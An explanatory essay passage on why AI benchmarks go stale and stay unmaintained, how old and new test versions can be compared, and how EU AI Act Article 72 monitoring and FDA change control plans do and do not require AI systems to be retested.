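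Only one of the five creators regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that model developers would soon train on any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to. They cited the time and money required and the lack of reward. One had meant to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anybody was using it. Another needed new data on mental health, which were hard to get.

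The developers who worked in industry said that company staff instead continually revise their own tests using conversation logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, and did not use published benchmarks for this. These internal tests may well fit current conditions better, but outsiders can rarely examine them. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology collect information about who uses which benchmark, and that the field agree on when to retire one. Software developers already do something similar when they warn users that they will stop supporting an old version.

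A sample of five people, mostly from the researchers' own network, can't show how common neglect is. But their reasons are plausible for any academic benchmark, since researchers get credit for publishing a new dataset but very little for repairing an old one.

### The case for leaving a benchmark fixed

Some benchmarks should stay the same so that differences in scores can't come from changes in the questions. If a model scores 80% on the 2025 version of a test and its successor scores 85% on the 2026 version, the difference could come from the models or from the questions.

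In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a score that require different evidence. A developer who wants to know whether the latest change helped needs a compass, a score that shows whether the system got better or worse but whose exact level hardly matters. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a certificate, a score whose level indicates how the system will perform where it is used. The old ImageNet test was a good compass, since models kept their ranking on the rebuilt one. A misleading compass wastes some of the developer's work, while a misleading certificate mostly harms people who had no part in the decision. Koyejo adds that regulators can't simply try a product first, as a company can, so they need evidence that is comparable across products.

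Even in regulation, the need for comparable scores is a reason to keep a test fixed, but scores on a fixed test can stop being comparable. Developers may train on the questions to different degrees, which changes the ranking. The answer key can also become wrong. If a benefits office keeps its old key after the eligibility rules change, a system that has learned the new rules will score lower than one that hasn't.

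Evaluators can keep an evaluation relevant and still compare results over time if they run the old and new versions side by side for a while. Suppose an older model scores 80% on the old version and 70% on the new one, while its successor scores 85% and 78%. The successor does better on both versions, by 5 and 8 points, and the new version is harder for both models. Evaluators should run the new questions on the older model before its provider withdraws it.

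### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The law could supply the incentive that benchmark developers lack. Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime" and check that the systems still comply with the Act. Where relevant, companies must also analyse how a system interacts with other AI systems. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and medical devices.

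A change in society can therefore trigger a response under Article 72 if it shows up in the performance data. If a hospital closes and its older patients move to another one, the provider of a diagnostic tool should notice that the tool has become less accurate there. But the article lists no outside events that require a retest, and it doesn't require providers to keep a holdout group. Without one, a provider could track accuracy carefully and still mistake a harmful self-fulfilling prediction for a success.

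The monitoring duty also has little to apply to yet. According to Digital Policy Alert, Article 72 became applicable on 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements that providers are supposed to monitor. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation also dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template. Instead, the European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* briefing, updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and describes the rest as still in development.

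The law's high-risk rules will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Suppose a company starts selling a hiring tool in early 2027 and never changes it. If applicants learn to write whatever gets a high score, the scores may become useless, but private employers could keep using the tool without the provider ever having to monitor it under Article 72.

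### Change control plans in the United States

Manufacturers normally need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make significant changes to a medical device, which is a problem for software that they want to retrain often. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how they can get changes approved in advance. The plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what their effects will be, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, which covered an earlier version of the guidance. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, though other modifications may still need one. The law firm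 Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

If such a plan already covers retraining on new patients' data, the manufacturer can adapt the software to an ageing population without waiting for another review. But the plan applies only when the manufacturer wants to modify the device, so it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to retest unchanged software when the patients change.

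Other countries may adopt the same approach, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for these plans (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The FDA may also go further. In August 2026, it asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market (FDA, 2026). AI is also among its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).
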